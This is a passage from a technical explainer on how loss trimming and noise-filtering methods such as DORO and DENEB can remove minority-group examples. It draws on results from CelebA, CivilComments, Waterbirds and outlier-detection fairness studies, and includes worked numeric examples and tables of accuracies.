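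Knowing the sizes would also settle this example, since one dataset has 3% noise and the other 5%, but it would not help if the minority and the noise were equally common. If the sizes are unknown or equal, the assumption has to concern something other than loss. For example, a method could assume that members of a minority resemble each other while mislabeled examples are scattered, or that a small set of labels can be trusted.

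### The trimming sweep on CelebA

Zhai and colleagues varied ε on CelebA with α fixed at 0.2. As ε increased, average accuracy fell slightly, while worst-group accuracy rose, peaked at ε = 0.005 for both CVaR-DORO and χ²-DORO, and then dropped. This pattern is consistent with trimming that removes noise first and then useful examples, including minority ones.

Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise and that the best ε is close to the true noise level. Their own results make this doubtful. In a separate search over both α and ε, χ²-DORO did best with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, although the noise in CelebA can't depend on α. The duplicate faces that Wu and colleagues found also suggest a higher rate. If one copy is wrong in each pair with conflicting blond labels, about 1.1% of the duplicated photographs are mislabeled, though some may only be ambiguous.

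The peak may instead mark the point where the harm from removing good examples begins to outweigh the benefit of removing bad ones. That point would depend on the noise rate, but also on the minority's size and losses.

Blond men, the smallest group, make up 0.85% of the training photographs. Trimming could in principle remove up to 59% of them at ε = 0.005 and all of them at ε = 0.01.

Zhai and colleagues report accuracies but not which photographs their method dropped. The logits from Ghaznavi and colleagues allow a rough estimate for an ordinarily trained network. If trimming removed the 0.5% of CelebA with the highest losses, or 814 photographs, and all of them were labeled blond, about 320 would be men and 495 women. Trimming would then remove 23% of the blond men but only 2% of the blond women. If half of the trimmed photographs were labeled not blond, it would still remove about 15%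 of the blond men and less than 1% of the blond women.

This estimate depends on the bell curves being accurate far into their tails, and a network trained with DORO would rank the photographs differently. Still, it suggests that trimming could remove a disproportionate share of a minority while leaving most of it. CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy of 72.2% at this ε is consistent with this, because a method that had discarded nearly all blond men would be unlikely to do so well.

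### What dropping examples from batches changes

A common defense of trimming is that ε can be far smaller than the minority's share, which works for large groups. In Kim and colleagues' survival simulation, with an 8% minority and 2% outliers, trimming 5% of the patients would, if it removed every outlier, remove at most three eighths of the minority.

The defense is weaker for the smallest groups in the DORO experiments. On CivilComments, the best setting was ε = 0.01 with batches of 128, which drops one comment per batch, or 0.8% of the data, while the smallest group makes up 0.4%.

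A better defense is that a photograph dropped from one batch can count in another that contains several worse ones. With batches of 400 and ε = 0.005, DORO drops a photograph if at most one of the other 399 has a higher loss. If a share q of the whole dataset has a higher loss, the probability is

(1 − q)³⁹⁹ + 399q(1 − q)³⁹⁸

When DORO keeps a high-loss photograph, CVaR at α = 0.2 gives it about five times its ordinary weight. The table combines the two effects, assuming the ranking stays the same.

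| Share of the data with a higher loss | Chance of being dropped | Average weight (ERM = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 0.3 |
| 0.2% | 81% | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 41% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 9% | 4.6 |

Only the 0.2% of photographs with the highest losses, about 330, get less weight than in ordinary training. Even if all of them showed blond men, more than three quarters of the blond men would still get at least their ordinary weight. By this measure, trimming in batches is much safer for minorities than permanently deleting the same share of the data.

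The photographs ranked at the very top benefit little. One with only 0.1% of the data ranked above it would count in about two of 30 epochs. Some of these photographs may be mislabeled, but others may show the people the model performs worst on.

The ranking of examples by loss also changes during training. If the model learns from the minority examples that DORO keeps, its loss on similar examples that DORO dropped may also fall below the cut-off, and DORO would then keep them. This requires that DORO keeps enough of the group at the start and that the group's members share features. Otherwise trimming can converge to a model for the majority alone, as in Shen and Sanghavi's theorem.

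### What noise filters remove

In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) studied what happens to minority examples when a filter removes label noise. They built datasets with both a spurious correlation and random label errors, then ran several existing methods for learning with noisy labels. These included DivideMix, which discards the labels of high-loss examples, and Co-teaching, which trains two networks that select low-loss examples for each other.

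In one dataset, the majority included almost 5,000 mislabeled examples. Nearly all the methods reduced that number to close to zero, but they also removed the correctly labeled minority examples. A user who measured only the remaining noise would have judged the filtering successful.

Ahn and Yun then gave the minority examples 50 times their ordinary weight while the methods ran. The methods could now remove the noise without removing the minority, because training had lowered the minority's losses first. This isn't a practical remedy, since it requires knowing which examples belong to the minority. But it shows that the filters had been removing these examples because the model had learned too little from them to lower their losses, not because of anything permanent about them.

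The practical version, DENEB, first trains a model on low-loss examples so that the model relies on the spurious correlation. It next samples each example in proportion to the entropy of that model's prediction, much as END does, and then applies a method for noisy labels. The default method is generalized cross-entropy (GCE), a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

The table gives percentage accuracy on test data meant to be free of the spurious correlation, after training with 10% label noise. In the first two datasets, minority examples are 1% of the training data. BAR contains photographs of actions, where the place is the shortcut, and BFFHQ contains faces, where age is a shortcut for gender.

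| Method | Colored digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BAR | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.2 | 25.4 | 54.4 | 71.4 |
| JTT | 63.2 | 23.8 | 55.7 | 70.2 |
| Co-teaching | 41.9 | 25.1 | 55.0 | 69.3 |
| DivideMix | 20.5 | 18.9 | 52.0 | 72.2 |
| GCE | 19.5 | 25.0 | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| DENEB | 91.8 | 26.1 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

On the colored digits, DivideMix and GCE alone cut accuracy roughly in half, while GCE after entropy-based sampling raised it to 91.8%. On BAR and BFFHQ, the three noise methods changed accuracy by less than three points. Filtering out the minority therefore hurts accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Perhaps ERM had already learned so little from the minority in BAR and BFFHQ that filtering it out could not lower accuracy much.

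These methods differ from DORO, and most of them remove a much larger share of the data than two photographs out of 400. But DORO also removes noise before it raises any weights at each step. Ahn and Yun's results suggest this is the wrong order when the minority starts with very high losses. DORO has the advantage of repeating both operations, so the extra weight from one step can lower the minority's losses before the next.

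### Whether outlier detectors flag minorities

Some fixes identify outliers by their features rather than their losses. In several papers, outlier detection researchers have studied whether detectors flag members of small groups too often.

*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) explains why outlier detectors might flag genuine minorities. A detector looks for points that are rare in the data, and members of a small group are rare by definition. In a simulation with two groups, the smaller group's outlier scores rose as the difference in group size grew, and the detector flagged its members more often than members of the larger group.

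The result depends on the detector, as Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) found in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*. They simulated two groups of 1,000 with the same share of true outliers, then removed up to 80% of one group at random. The detectors reacted differently:

- Isolation forest, which scores points by how few random cuts separate them from the rest, flagged the smaller group much more often.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and reconstructs it, also flagged the smaller group more often. The group contributed little to the total training loss, so the network reconstructed its members poorly.
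- Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors, flagged the smaller group less often. The group's real outliers were harder to tell from its other members once both had become sparse.

The autoencoder is the closest to loss trimming because its outlier score is a training loss. A model that learns little from a small group gives it high losses, which make the group's members look like outliers. Local outlier factor gave the opposite result, so not every outlier detector has this problem. However, it increasingly flagged small subgroups when the simulated minority broke up into many of them.

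*A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (Davidson and Ravi, 2020) shows that counting flags for one attribute at a time can miss unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes. In its small example, a detector flags four of eight people. Half of the flagged people are women and half are married, as in the whole group, but the flagged people are exactly the married men and the unmarried women. Davidson and Ravi's test searches for such combinations, and they judged the output of five classic detectors on census data to be unfair. They don't report how often each detector flagged each group, so the size of the effect is unclear.

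None of these detectors uses class labels, so their results apply only indirectly to trimming by classification loss. The results are more relevant to methods that prune examples by their position in feature space, such as Chen and colleagues' pruning of JTT's error set.

FairOD, the detector that Shekhar and colleagues propose, aims to flag the same share of every group. Trimming by this rule would remove the same fraction ε from each group, so no group could disappear. But FairOD needs group labels during training, which label-free methods lack. Shekhar and colleagues point out that flagging people at random satisfies the equal-rate condition, so they add a term that preserves the original ranking within each group, but in trimming that ranking may be wrong.

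### When the minority's labels are noisier

Equal trimming rates would also be wrong if some groups have more label errors than others. Jo and colleagues model this by giving each group g its own noise rate η_g, the probability that an example from that group has a wrong label. The overall noise rate is the average of these rates, weighted by group size.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples belong to a minority in which 20% of labels are wrong, and 20 of the other 950 are mislabeled. The overall noise rate is 3%. A filter that removed only the mislabeled examples, and all of them, would remove ten minority examples, a fifth of the group, but only 2% of the majority. A filter that removed 3% of each group would remove one or two minority examples and leave at least eight of the group's ten wrong labels. A higher removal rate for the minority is therefore not by itself evidence of unfair trimming.

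Loss trimming can remove the correctly labeled minority examples and keep the mislabeled ones, which is worse than removing too many minority examples. Suppose the model relies entirely on a spurious correlation. It misclassifies the 40 correctly labeled minority examples, so they have high losses. The ten mislabeled minority examples have low losses, because the shortcut leads the model to predict their wrong labels. The 20 mislabeled majority examples also have high losses. Trimming with ε = 0.06 removes all 60 high-loss examples, so the only minority examples left are the ten with wrong labels.

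The same could happen in Jo and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, which flipped 60% of the minority labels and left only about 96 minority images with correct labels. With ε set to the overall noise rate of 3%, trimming removes 144 images, enough to include all 96 if the model relies on the background. Jo and colleagues didn't test trimming in this setting, so it's unknown how often a trained network would come close to this worst case.

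Annotators who misjudge an unfamiliar group could cause this problem. If they mostly label its members according to a stereotype, a model that has learned the same stereotype will have low loss on the mislabeled examples.

### Choosing the settings without group labels

A user with group labels for some validation data can avoid much of this problem by trying several values of ε and comparing the worst group's performance. Without those labels, the user can't simply choose the ε with the lowest objective, because that would always favor the most trimming. In the dataset of 1,000 examples, the objective falls from 2.2 to 1.0, 0.48 and 0.1 as ε increases, although the model never changes.

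Fixing ε and comparing models doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose model A has the usual losses of 0.1 on the majority, 1.0 on the minority and 3.0 on the mislabeled examples. Model B lowers the minority's loss to 0.5 but raises the majority's to 0.15. Its loss on the mislabeled examples also rises to 3.5, because a better model gives wrong labels a lower probability. The table compares the two on validation data with the same mix of examples, using α = 0.05.

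| Selection rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.23 | 0.27 | A |
| CVaR | 2.2 | 2.3 | A |
| CVaR-DORO, ε = 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| CVaR-DORO, ε = 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.30 | B |
| CVaR-DORO, ε = 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |

Without trimming, the wrong labels in the validation data determine which model is chosen, and with too much trimming the majority does. Only the two middle values of ε select the model that is better for the minority. If the identities are swapped, those same values select the wrong model, because Model B would then have learned more of the wrong labels while the minority's loss rose from 3.0 to 3.5.

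The selection rules that Zhai and colleagues tried on CelebA did badly on the worst group, partly because they tended to select models with high average accuracy. For CVaR-DORO, the epoch chosen with group labels had an average test accuracy of 92.9%. The epoch with the highest average validation accuracy reached 95.6%, a gain of 2.7 points, but its worst-group accuracy was 27 points lower. Choosing the epoch with the lowest CVaR or CVaR-DORO risk gave almost the same average accuracy as choosing by average validation accuracy.

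Zhai and colleagues also mention two selection rules by Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, which still did much worse than selection with group labels.

Ahn and Yun's experiments are somewhat more encouraging. They tuned every method on a tenth of the training data, with its noisy labels and spurious correlation, and DENEB still reached 91.8% accuracy on the colored digits. On the other three datasets, it beat ERM by 0.6 to 8 points. But color is an unusually easy shortcut to detect, and the experiments measured accuracy over all test images rather than on the worst group, so it is uncertain whether the same tuning would protect a group like the blond men in CelebA.
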